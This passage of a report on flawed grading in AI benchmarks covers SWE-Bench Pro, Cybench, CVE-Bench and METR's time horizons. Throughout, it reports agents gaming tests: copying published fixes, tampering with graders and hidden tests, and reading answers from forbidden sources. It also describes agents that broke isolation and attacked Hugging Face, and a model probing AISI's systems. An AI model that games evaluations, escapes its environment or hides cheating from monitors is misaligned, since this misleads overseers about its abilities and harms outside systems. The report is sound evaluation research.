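Cursor closed both routes at once, so these figures don't show how much each one mattered. Its transcripts suggest that the internet mattered more for Opus 4.8. An AI auditor, which did not know which runs had passed, found that the model had looked up the fix online in 57% of its SWE-Bench Pro runs and had taken it from the history in 9%. In one run on another benchmark, the agent couldn't reproduce a bug from 2019 in the installed copy of the program, so it inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and began looking for the fix.

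The auditor concluded that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its passes on SWE-Bench Pro, or about 400 of the 731 tasks. The model passed only about 100 fewer tasks in the restricted environment, so it could apparently have solved most of the other 300 by itself. Subtracting all 400 from its score would therefore understate its ability.

Dan and colleagues found much the same while repairing SWE-Bench Pro. A leading model had copied fixes word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of those tasks and failed the other 114. A transcript review that counts every copied answer as a false pass can therefore overstate how much copying inflated the score by a factor of three or four.

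This also explains why Cursor's 14-point drop is much smaller than the gaps Shao and colleagues report. They calculated G for cases where the shortcut made a large difference, while a whole benchmark includes many tasks on which the agent did not use the shortcut or did not need it.

The restricted score may understate a model's ability. The tests sometimes require a detail that the description leaves out, which a copied fix contains but a fix the agent writes itself may not. So on some of the tasks that agents no longer pass in the restricted environment, the tests may be rejecting correct solutions. Agents also lose access to online documentation, which a working programmer would use. The restricted score is therefore better evidence that a model has reached a capability threshold than that it lacks a dangerous capability.

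These results come from one company, Cursor, and Jain does not report how accurate its auditor was. He says the size of the drop depends on the prompt, and that models tried to cheat more when told to keep working without stopping. But Cursor's own model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, a result the company had no reason to exaggerate.

Others have found drops of similar size. Dan and colleagues cite SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the benchmark, in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes. A blog post about the repaired benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), reports a drop of 21.48 points for the model GLM-5.2.

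Some evidence also supports the finding of almost no effect for Opus 4.6. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, closed the same two routes in its own tests, though it blocked only GitHub. In CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, slightly more than the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported with different software. Datacurve found this model reading fixes from the history, so it seems to have used the shortcut without gaining much from it.

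### How well the remedies work

Putting the answers out of the agent's reach has the strongest evidence behind it, because scores fell in reruns where evaluators did this. A list of blocked sites will usually miss a few, as Poolside found, and CAIS warns that stronger models may find ways around its own fixes. It is safer to block everything and then allow what the task needs. Epoch AI goes further, allowing no network access at all and deleting all history from after the date of each issue, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Cutting off the network suits repairs to old Python projects, but some tasks need the internet, such as a Terminal-Bench task that requires the agent to download a video.

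These measures cannot remove an answer that the model memorised in training, and the model may still try to look for one. After the company Superconductor cut the repository history and blocked GitHub, its audit found no further use of later fixes, but two agents had still tried to download the missing history. When Poolside explicitly told one version of its model that was especially prone to cheating not to use existing solutions, it cheated less but did not stop.

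SWE-Bench Pro originally ran its tests in the same environment where the agent had worked, so changes the agent made there could affect its grade even if they were not part of its patch. Dan and colleagues saw this happen with the internet closed, when some agents that could not download a fix tampered with other software that the project relies on. The revised benchmark applies the patch to a fresh copy of the project and grades it there, which discards any such changes.

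There is some evidence that a well-protected grader can withstand deliberate attack. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 4.1 in which all but one kind of requested attack on the grading software failed. Separating the grader from the agent would also have helped with much of AutoLab, where 19 of the 24 available shortcuts involved either the grading process or hidden files that the agent could read.

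But it does not address copied answers. In the audits where Shao and colleagues had complete records, publicly available answers accounted for 303 of 352 misleading results. Most of these came from Frontier Science, so the proportion may be lower for coding.

Neither remedy strengthens weak tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability* found patches that gamed the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks from the revised SWE-Bench Pro. In one patch, a security setting rejected only the two inputs used in the tests. This is not surprising, because the engineers who revised the benchmark had written almost no new tests. The result shows what someone looking for gaps can find, but it doesn't measure how often models exploit them.

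Most of these problems came to light when reviewers read transcripts after the runs. They found the inflated IQuest score and the successive ways in which Poolside's agents reached existing solutions, which helps evaluators decide which loopholes to close next. Evaluators also review transcripts from hacking benchmarks and METR's time-horizon runs. Review doesn't prevent shortcuts, and any that reviewers miss still affect the score. It therefore works best together with the other two remedies, since a closed environment leaves fewer successful shortcuts to find.

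### What reviewers miss and misread

A reviewer can judge only what the transcript contains. It shows that a model relied on memorized information only if the model's output mentions it, as GPT-5.2's did when it referred to Django's release notes from memory. Some transcripts cut off long outputs or record that a file changed without recording how, and HackDetect instructs the judge to lower its confidence in such cases. Some agents also have web-search tools that run outside the environment, so a log of the environment's activity would not capture those searches. Poolside has started to record its agents' network requests to fill part of this gap.

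Even a complete record of a run can contain nothing that looks suspicious. In a speed test that Shao and colleagues studied, the benchmark ran each program on some inputs to warm up, then timed it on the same inputs. The submitted program stored its results during the warm-up, so the benchmark timed how fast it could look them up. Storing results is normal programming practice, so a reviewer who read the transcript and the code but didn't know how the benchmark measured time would have had no reason to object.

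The opposite mistake is to treat ordinary work as cheating. Programmers often search a project's history to learn why the code is the way it is. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls such searches "hacking-susceptible", meaning they could lead an agent to the answer. Gui counts a routine look through the history as honest, even if it happens to turn up a later fix. The same transcript could therefore raise the cheating rate in one study and not in the other.

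Gui's own categories have a similar problem. The most serious category includes listing the packages and libraries installed on the machine, on the grounds that the agent may be looking for a newer copy of the project. But one of the 20 tasks was to repair a package that did not meet a dependency requirement, and another was to find out why FFmpeg could not link to a library. Checking what is installed is an obvious first step on tasks like these, so a reviewer has to infer why the agent ran the command.

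Adams and colleagues could not settle whether an agent had cheated on a Terminal-Bench task that involved reconstructing a program for drawing realistic images. The agent searched for related problems and found a small program of the same kind on its author's website, which it used as inspiration but did not copy directly. They say that this "cannot be dismissed as cheating outright", since good programmers also look for similar problems that someone has already solved. Running the task again without access to that website would at least show whether the agent needed it.

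## Grading in evaluations of hacking ability

An evaluation of hacking ability usually gives the model a system to attack and checks for a sign that the attack worked. Most graders in these evaluations don't run a test suite on the model's code, but like test suites, they can pass a model that lacks the skill or fail one that has it.

### Signs of a successful attack

A common sign of a successful hack is a *flag*, a secret string hidden in the target. The idea comes from capture-the-flag contests, in which people break into deliberately vulnerable systems and submit the string as proof. Cybench, a benchmark of 40 challenges from past contests, works this way. Its grader only has to compare the submitted string with the flag, so it hardly ever accepts a wrong answer. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that every model it examined had tried to guess a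 Cybench flag at least once, and that no guess had succeeded.

A correct flag doesn't show how the model got it. Contestants and organisers often publish their solutions after a contest, and CAISI's agents found one flag in a configuration file they could read.

A grader can also check whether the model can crash a program. The model writes an input meant to make the program fail, and the grader runs the program on it. Since a program can crash for many reasons, a stricter grader also tries the input on a version with the flaw fixed. If only the old version crashes, the input almost certainly reaches that flaw. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to certify the attacks in a benchmark of security repairs. Even then, a crash doesn't show that the model could break in, because many flaws that crash a program don't let an attacker take control of it.

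A grader can also check for a change in the target, such as a new file or a server that stops responding. This is closer to real harm, but very different actions can cause the same change. Zhu and colleagues point out in their checklist that the grader also needs a complete list of the changes a successful attack could cause. Otherwise, the grader will reject some attacks that worked.

As on SWE-bench, all these checks are pass or fail, so a model that works out most of an attack scores zero if it never produces the required sign of success.

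### The success checks in CVE-Bench

CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack web applications through real vulnerabilities listed in CVE, a public catalogue. An attack counts as successful if it has one of several specified effects, such as taking the application offline. Zhu and colleagues found two faults in how the benchmark checked for these effects.

One grading flaw affected attacks in which an agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the length of the delay. The grader looked in the database's log for a command typical of such attacks but didn't check that the database had carried it out. Agents could therefore pass without extracting anything, which overstated their performance by 32.5%.

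The other fault affected attacks that trick an application into contacting a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether something had contacted the server, which the agents could do themselves. Zhu and colleagues became suspicious because agents consistently passed this part in trial runs. After they blocked the agents' direct access to the server, success rates fell by 10%.

Overall, the corrections reduced the overestimate by 33 percentage points, and cybersecurity experts confirmed this result. The figures for the two faults add up to more than that, perhaps because some runs benefited from both, but Zhu and colleagues do not explain how the figures combine.

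CAISI found a further loophole in its own version of CVE-Bench, which includes some private tasks. Agents were supposed to take a server down by using a particular flaw, but several models overloaded it instead. In CAISI's overview of the audit, Hamin and Edelman report that at least 4.8% of the runs on this benchmark succeeded through this kind of cheating. Overloading a server is a real but crude attack, and even GPT-4o, one of the weaker models in the audit, managed it. These passes are therefore poor evidence that a model can exploit a software flaw.

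### Repairs that leave the weakness in place

Some evaluations ask the model to repair a vulnerability instead of attacking it. The grader usually replays a known attack on the repaired program and runs the project's tests. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes what each kind of check shows. Building the program shows whether the code is still valid, replaying the attack shows whether one known input still causes a crash, and running the older tests shows whether existing behaviour has survived. Tests that the developers wrote for their fix cover inputs close to the bug. A repair can pass all of these checks and still be vulnerable to an attack that nobody has tried.

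Iranmanesh and colleagues measured how often a repair stops one attack but leaves the same weakness open to another, using 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects. One AI agent wrote a working attack, and another repaired the program until that attack failed. The first agent then looked for another way to exploit the same weakness in the repaired program, and found one in 41 of the 101 runs.

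The researchers call 41% an upper limit because their software rejected exact repeats but couldn't detect whether a new attack was a variation on the old one. This hardly matters for grading, because a repair is incomplete if a slight variation of the attack still works.

The final repairs are more direct evidence about grading. After several rounds, 98 repairs had blocked every attack the agent found, passed checks for damage to existing behaviour and satisfied two human reviewers. Iranmanesh and colleagues then tested them against hidden attacks that the projects' official fixes stop, and 22 of the 98 (22%) let at least one of these attacks through. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might write better repairs.

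The official fixes were often incomplete too. For 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities, the researchers had at least one attack that still worked after the official fix. One of these vulnerabilities was in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. Its developers added a check in 2016 to stop archives from writing files outside a chosen folder, but the check could mistake a similarly named folder for the right one. They corrected the check more than nine years later. A grader that treats the official fix as the reference solution would accept another repair with the same gap.

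A repair can also stop an attack by breaking the program. *CodeMechanic* (2026), which presents a repair tool, manually checked 51 of the tool's repairs that had blocked the known attack. Seventeen broke something the program was supposed to do. Another 17 were acceptable as a stopgap but left problems that the developers' own fix solved, and the last 17 worked as well as that fix.

*PatchBench* (2026) is designed to catch both kinds of error by testing each repair against many variants of the original attack and against harmless inputs that run through the same code. This remedy is much like adding tests to SWE-bench.

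### Dreadnode's audit of Cybench

Graders for attacks have a further problem because agents may get the answer from somewhere other than the attack. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) examined how often this happens on Cybench. They work for Dreadnode, a security company that has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells the platform they used for the tests.

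The researchers gave 22 models from seven developers the benchmark's 23 medium-difficulty challenges. Each agent had up to 30 minutes and could search the web. They ran every challenge under three prompts. The baseline prompt didn't mention cheating. The standard prompt told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately and not to look for the flag or a solution online. The strictest prompt listed the forbidden actions and warned that the evaluation was monitored and that breaking the rules would mean automatic failure.

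This produced 1,518 transcripts. An AI judge read each one, and a program searched for signs of cheating that the judge tended to miss in long transcripts. The judge then reconsidered the cases where the two disagreed, and a person settled any remaining disagreements. The results exclude 23 runs in which Grok 4.20 hardly attempted the tasks.

With the baseline prompt, agents passed 210 of 506 runs (41.5%). In 78 of those passes (37.1%), the transcript showed cheating, nearly always a web search for the solution. The other 132 passes, 26.1% of all runs, were clean. Twenty-one of the 22 models cheated at least once.

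The prompts reduced the share of runs with any attempt to cheat from 33.0% to 18.6% under the standard wording and 8.5% under the strictest. But eight models still had passes that involved cheating under the strictest prompt. Web searches for solutions became much rarer, while attempts to find the answer in the evaluation's files and systems rose slightly, from 15 runs to 20. In a summary on Dreadnode's website, Kouremetis says the prompts made four models cheat more. The paper attributes such increases to chance, which is more plausible because each model attempted each challenge only once per prompt.

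"Cheating" is a slightly harsh word for the baseline results, since nobody had told those agents not to search. The researchers also flagged any search that named the challenge or the contest, so if an agent found nothing useful and then solved the challenge by itself, its solution would still not be counted as a clean pass.

For this reason, the clean rate of 26.1% probably understates what the models can do. Several of them did much better when told not to cheat:

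| Model | Baseline passes (clean) | Standard prompt (clean) | Strictest prompt (clean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 (8) | 20 (20) | 14 (14) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 (15) | 17 (12) | 18 (17) |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 (15) | 17 (17) | 16 (16) |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 (2) | 11 (9) | 8 (7) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 (3) | 11 (10) | 10 (10) |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 (1) | 3 (3) | 2 (2) |

GPT-5.4 passed ten challenges at baseline, but only two of those passes were clean, and Kouremetis and colleagues describe its score as inflated fivefold. Under the standard prompt, however, it solved nine challenges cleanly. It could apparently do most of what its raw score suggested, but took the easier route when its instructions didn't rule that out. The same was true of Opus 4.8.

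The 21 models other than Grok 4.20 passed 42.4% of their baseline runs, and passed 26.9% without cheating. Under the standard prompt, they solved 36.0% without cheating. So cheating inflated the estimate of their ability by perhaps 6 points, less than the 15-point gap between the baseline scores with and without cheated passes. Cursor's reruns of SWE-Bench Pro also suggest that counting only passes without cheating understates ability, since Opus 4.8 could solve most of the tasks for which it had looked up the fix.

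The clean baseline rate is therefore the more cautious figure to use when arguing that a model has reached a threshold, and the raw baseline rate is more cautious when arguing that a model lacks a capability.

### Why earlier audits found less cheating

Two earlier audits of Cybench reported far less cheating. Hamin and Edelman give a rate of 0.3% for CAISI's logs. The Meerkat study of April 2026, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, found that 16 of 464 successful transcripts (3.4%) involved cheating, according to Kouremetis and colleagues. These figures divide different counts by different totals:

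| Audit | What it counted | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Successes due to cheating | All runs | 0.3% |
| Meerkat | Successes due to cheating | Successful runs | 3.4% |
| Dreadnode, baseline | Successes with signs of cheating | Successful runs | 37.1% |
| Dreadnode, baseline | Successes with signs of cheating | All runs | 15.4% |
| Dreadnode, baseline | Any attempt to cheat | All runs | 33.0% |
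| Dreadnode, strictest prompt | Successes with signs of cheating | Successful runs | 5.9% |
| Dreadnode, strictest prompt | Successes with signs of cheating | All runs | 2.2% |

Dividing by the same kind of total removes only part of the gap. Dreadnode's baseline rate is still about 50 times CAISI's when both are calculated as shares of all runs, and 11 times Meerkat's when both are calculated as shares of successful runs.

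Differences in models and tools account for some of the rest. CAISI reviewed old logs from models such as GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek's R1. It found only four successes that came from online solutions, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, the two strongest OpenAI models in the set. CAISI's agents had to fetch web pages with general programming tools, while Dreadnode gave its agents a search tool. A search tool makes looking up an answer much easier, and perhaps makes it seem more acceptable.

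The share of successes with signs of cheating also depends on the instructions. It fell to 5.9% under Dreadnode's strictest prompt, not far above Meerkat's 3.4%. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluations may already include instructions that discourage cheating.

The audits also differ in what they accept as proof. CAISI had people confirm every successful case and calls its figures lower limits, because its AI reviewer may have missed some cases. It left failed attempts out of its rates, although it says they were much more common than successful ones. Meerkat counted a search only if the agent obtained a published solution, whereas Dreadnode counted the search itself.

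The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also counts attempts to cheat, but on its own hacking tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates between 7.8% and 14.1% for five models, from 475 runs each. These are lower than Dreadnode's 33.0%, but AISI counts only actions that are out of scope or against the rules, and Dreadnode's baseline had no such rules. AISI says in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that its staff read transcripts for every capability result it publishes and that, as far as they know, no successful cheating has inflated those results.

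None of these rates carries over to another evaluation, so each score needs its own audit. Kouremetis and colleagues checked the seven developers' published reports and found that four developers evaluate hacking ability, but none of those four says it audited the results for cheating.

### Whether a shortcut is itself a sign of danger

In most evaluations, a shortcut only makes the result invalid. If a model copies a fix for a Python library, the evaluator learns nothing about its programming ability and little else of interest. In hacking evaluations, a shortcut can also be evidence of ability, because much of hacking consists of getting into systems by unplanned routes. A model that breaks out of its test environment may have shown a more dangerous skill than the one the evaluation was meant to measure.

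The clearest case comes from OpenAI, which in July 2026 was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they must exploit a given software flaw and recover a flag. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the benchmark's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They also wrongly believed that the scorer would check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way.

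These runs are worthless as a measurement of the intended skill, because a pass on an impossible task would have been false and a failure gives no information about the agent. But they provide evidence of hacking ability that is hard to dismiss, because the agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company with its own defences rather than a puzzle built to be solved. A developer who looked only at ExploitGym scores could have recorded repeated failures and missed the break-in.

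The usual remedy, hiding the answers, works against agents that look for them, but METR found that these agents were trying to pass a check that did not exist. Making the scorer stricter, or making it seem strict to agents, may lead to more attacks on it. Checking in advance that every task was solvable would have removed one of the causes.

The incident is weaker evidence of what any single model can do, because hundreds of agents worked together for days, while a capability threshold usually concerns one model with suitable tools. METR's team, which included a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research, had to rely on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, and it calls these agents often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, but METR says the report marks any important omissions.

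AISI describes a smaller case of the same kind. A misconfigured task was impossible to solve, and the model kept looking for a way around it until its attempt to reach AISI's evaluation systems set off a security alert. The grader would have recorded the run as an ordinary failure. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

Most shortcuts take little skill. Nearly all the cheating in Dreadnode's baseline runs consisted of looking for published solutions. Neither Dreadnode nor AISI found a clear relationship between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, so a high cheating rate doesn't indicate that a model is good at hacking.

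A shortcut is therefore evidence of danger only if the same action would work on a real target. Searching for the write-up of an old contest challenge would not help against a system that nobody has publicly broken into, but it might help against one with a well-known flaw, where real attackers also look up published attacks. Overloading a server can work outside a test, but people could do that long before language models. Thresholds for hacking ability are about breaking into defended companies.

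Evaluators can respect both sides of the dispute by keeping two records. A run that used a shortcut should not count towards the score for the intended skill, but the shortcut should still inform the assessment of what the model can do. This matters most when a developer wants to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous. Throwing out the invalid runs could remove the best evidence against that argument, and missing a capability is usually the more serious mistake. AISI has started to measure such behaviour directly, and in September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

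### What saturated benchmarks can still rule out

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models pass nearly all of it. Anthropic called Cybench saturated in its report on Claude Opus 4.6, which passed close to 100% of the tasks. Kouremetis and colleagues object that Anthropic had not audited the transcripts. But in their own runs, the model solved 17 of the 23 challenges cleanly under the strictest prompt, with one attempt of at most 30 minutes per challenge. An audit would probably have lowered Anthropic's figure without changing the conclusion that the model can do most of these tasks.

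The problem extends well beyond Cybench. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that public hacking benchmarks were "totally saturated" and "useless" by the end of 2025 (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, July 2026). He said they test only the basics and are very far from showing whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. Armadin sells testing by AI agents, so it gains if customers distrust the public benchmarks, but the scores support his claim that they are saturated.

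Saturated benchmarks can still help to rule out a capability in weaker models, so calling them useless goes too far. GPT-5.4 Mini never passed more than three of Dreadnode's 23 challenges, even without a ban on searching for the answers. Cheating can only have raised that score, and a flag grader is unlikely to reject a correct answer. It is therefore fair to conclude that this model, with the tools and time it had, could not solve most medium-difficulty contest challenges.

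That conclusion is narrow. Thirteen of the 23 challenges are about cryptography, so a model could do badly on them and still be good at moving through a company's network. Better tools or more training could also change the result. Slater said his company's agents surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, after additional training and with help from human experts. A low score is particularly weak reassurance when a model's weights are public, because anyone with the resources can train it further.

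For a model near the top of the scale, a saturated benchmark can show only that the model has the basic skills. It can't show that the model is unable to carry out a longer attack, or separate one strong model from another. It can still expose a faulty evaluation. If a model that should pass nearly everything scores 40%, it may be refusing the tasks, its tools may not be working, or it may be deliberately underperforming. Its failures on harder tests in the same environment then shouldn't count as evidence of inability.

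To argue that the strongest models lack dangerous hacking abilities, evaluators need tests that those models still fail. AISI has been building increasingly hard tests since 2023, including simulations of attacks with many steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges and significant improvement on these simulations, so models may soon pass the harder tests too. Slater suggests also measuring how much effort and money an attack takes. This could still distinguish between models after all of them can complete the attack.

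## Grading in evaluations of AI research and long autonomous work

Many evaluations of AI research already score agents on a finer scale than pass or fail. The agent has to speed up the code that trains a language model, optimise a computation, or lower a model's *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model predicts. The agent's score is the time it saves or the loss it reaches. In other evaluations, the agent has to produce a finished piece of software that would take a skilled person hours or days. Developers and outside evaluators use both kinds to judge how close AI systems are to automating AI research.

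### Scores based on speed or loss

When the task is to make a program faster, the grader has to time the program and check that its results are still right. An agent can improve the measured time by finding a better method, but also by skipping part of the work, reusing stored answers or interfering with the timing. Loss has a similar weakness as a measure, because an agent can lower it by training on the data used for scoring.

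The correctness check is often the weaker part of the grader, as in KernelBench, a benchmark of GPU routines. Shortcuts were also common in the research tasks of AutoLab and BaitBench.

Speed scores also favour the most suspicious results. A program that skips the work can beat every program that does it by a wide margin, whereas on a pass-or-fail test a wrong program can at best tie with a right one. An agent that tries many versions and keeps the fastest will therefore tend to keep one that skips the work.

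Chance can produce a false improvement even if nobody cheats. Suppose a model's training time varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about 0.5%, and an agent tries 20 changes that make no real difference. The fastest of the 20 runs will look about 0.9% faster than average, and the fastest of 100 about 1.3%. Evaluators can correct for this by rerunning the winning version several times and counting only the new runs.

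### Speed-ups that turned out to be noise

METR ran into this problem in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time in 82 steps, from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR had six AI models try to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 per attempt for computing and running costs, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

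GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but METR's verification found that their gains were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. Improvements this small are easy to confuse with random noise, so without the verification all four models might have seemed able to advance the record.

METR used the results to estimate an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an AI agent and human programmers would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better value only below that budget. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. They depend on a very uncertain figure for the cost of human work, about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, which METR derived from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each past improvement.

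The contest's maintainer also reviewed the agents' ideas and thought that about 70% could in principle go into the project, though many were not very original. His review helps establish whether a change is a legitimate contribution, which timing can't measure. The repeated timing is still needed because a sensible idea may save no time.

### The 50% time horizon

METR's best-known measure covers software tasks of very different lengths. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined the *50% time horizon* as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The researchers first timed people with relevant expertise on the tasks. METR then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the curve is

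P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the model's horizon, and b determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 50% when t equals h. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the model completes 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon refers to human working time, so a model may finish an eight-hour task in much less than eight hours. The horizon also doesn't mean that the model can be trusted with tasks of that length, since it fails half of them.

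The estimate depends on which tasks are in the collection. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set called Time Horizon 1.1 in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace skilled workers. He objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, and that its tasks are unrealistic. METR itself lists several ways its tasks differ from real work. For example, software can score all of them, few penalize mistakes, and none requires working with other agents.

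Witkin's objection is a strong argument against taking a ten-hour horizon to mean that a model can do any ten-hour job. The measure can still help compare models on similar tasks. But automatic scoring also gives agents something to exploit, which has become a serious problem for these comparisons too.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but could not settle on a number. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

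METR normally counts such runs as failures. It also calculated what would happen if it left them out or accepted them as successes:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. In working time, the estimates range from a day and a half to nearly seven weeks, and the upper end of the interval for discarded runs is more than five years.

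An invented example shows how a few runs can have this effect. A model attempts ten two-hour tasks and honestly completes eight. It also attempts ten 32-hour tasks, of which it honestly completes two, fails four and cheats on four. The results on the short tasks are the same under every rule, but the fitted curve is not:

| Treatment of the four cheated runs | Success on 32-hour tasks | Steepness b | Fitted horizon |
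|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 2 of 10 | 1.0 | 8 hours |
| Discard | 2 of 6 | 0.75 | 13 hours |
| Count as success | 6 of 10 | 0.35 | 101 hours |

When the cheated runs count as successes, the model passes more than half of even the longest tasks. The curve also becomes much flatter, so it crosses 50% at a task length far beyond them. The 101-hour figure comes entirely from extending the curve, and nobody has tested the model on a task that long.

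METR's collection has the same weakness among its longest tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Discarding the cheated runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. Estimates in this range are rough even without a dispute about cheating. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and so had few failures that could show the limit of its ability.

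### Which way of counting is fairest

Counting a cheated run as a failure assumes that the model could not have completed the task honestly. Cursor's reruns of SWE-Bench Pro with Opus 4.8 suggest that this assumption is often wrong, so the 11.3-hour figure may understate what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. Counting the run as a success, however, credits the model with work it didn't do.

Discarding runs in which the model cheats works only if the model is as likely to cheat on tasks it could solve as on tasks it could not. If it cheats mainly when it gets stuck, discarding those runs removes mostly failures and makes the estimated horizon too long. The evidence is mixed. Gui saw agents search for answers mostly on the hardest tasks, but models in *ImpossibleBench* cheated more on the easier SWE-bench tasks.

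All three rules also depend on reviewers finding the cheating. If they missed one of the four cheated runs in the invented example and counted it as a success, even the strictest rule would give a horizon of 11 hours instead of 8. METR adds that its prompts and the wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks would give a better estimate than any of the three rules, because it would replace an assumption about those runs with a measured result.

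### Why METR still judged the risk

METR did not consider any of its three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It based these conclusions on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones.

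This is a comparison with other models, which is reasonable as long as those models are clearly below the threshold. The time horizon could not have supported the conclusion, because showing that a model is unable to do something requires an upper limit on its ability. METR's upper limits were 40 hours under the most favourable rule and 11,400 hours under another.

A few months earlier, a time horizon could still help in judging a model's risk. In its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Even the upper end was less than a working day, and METR judged the model a low-risk step beyond its predecessor.

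The comparison with existing models also has weaknesses. OpenAI supplied the other scores, and if they also came from automated graders, some of the same cheating may have raised them. The scores would then overstate the model's ability, which would not weaken an argument that its ability is limited. A sudden jump in capability would be a bigger problem, because the past trend cannot reveal one. The argument also gets weaker as the best existing models approach a threshold.

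METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved. If OpenAI's monitoring catches cheating and attempts to hide it, it would probably also catch more dangerous behaviour. But METR warned that a future model with a cleaner record might only have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator would then see fewer cheated runs and trust the time horizon estimate more, even though undetected cheating had made it less reliable.

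### Horizons for later models

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR has limited capacity and may skip some model releases. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's evaluations of newer public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The rest of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

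According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which describes the update based on reporting by The Information, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon changed at least 24-fold depending on how cheating was treated, so readers need to know how many of a newer model's runs involved cheating before putting much weight on its figure.

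The new collection includes much longer tasks, but people have not always done them from start to finish. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, says that METR estimated how long these tasks would take. Errors in those estimates directly affect the horizon, so if every task took people half as long as METR estimated, the horizon would be half as long.

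METR also added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

An agent cannot pass the first of these tasks by reading a hidden test, because there isn't one. Human graders, however, are slow and expensive, and their standards differ. Still, the contrast with the software tasks fits what Epoch AI found when it looked for faster progress in several measures of AI ability. Progress had sped up on three of them, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and developers can therefore train models intensively. A long horizon on such tasks may be a poor guide to ability in the parts of research that software cannot grade, including choosing what to work on.

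### How Anthropic judges its research threshold

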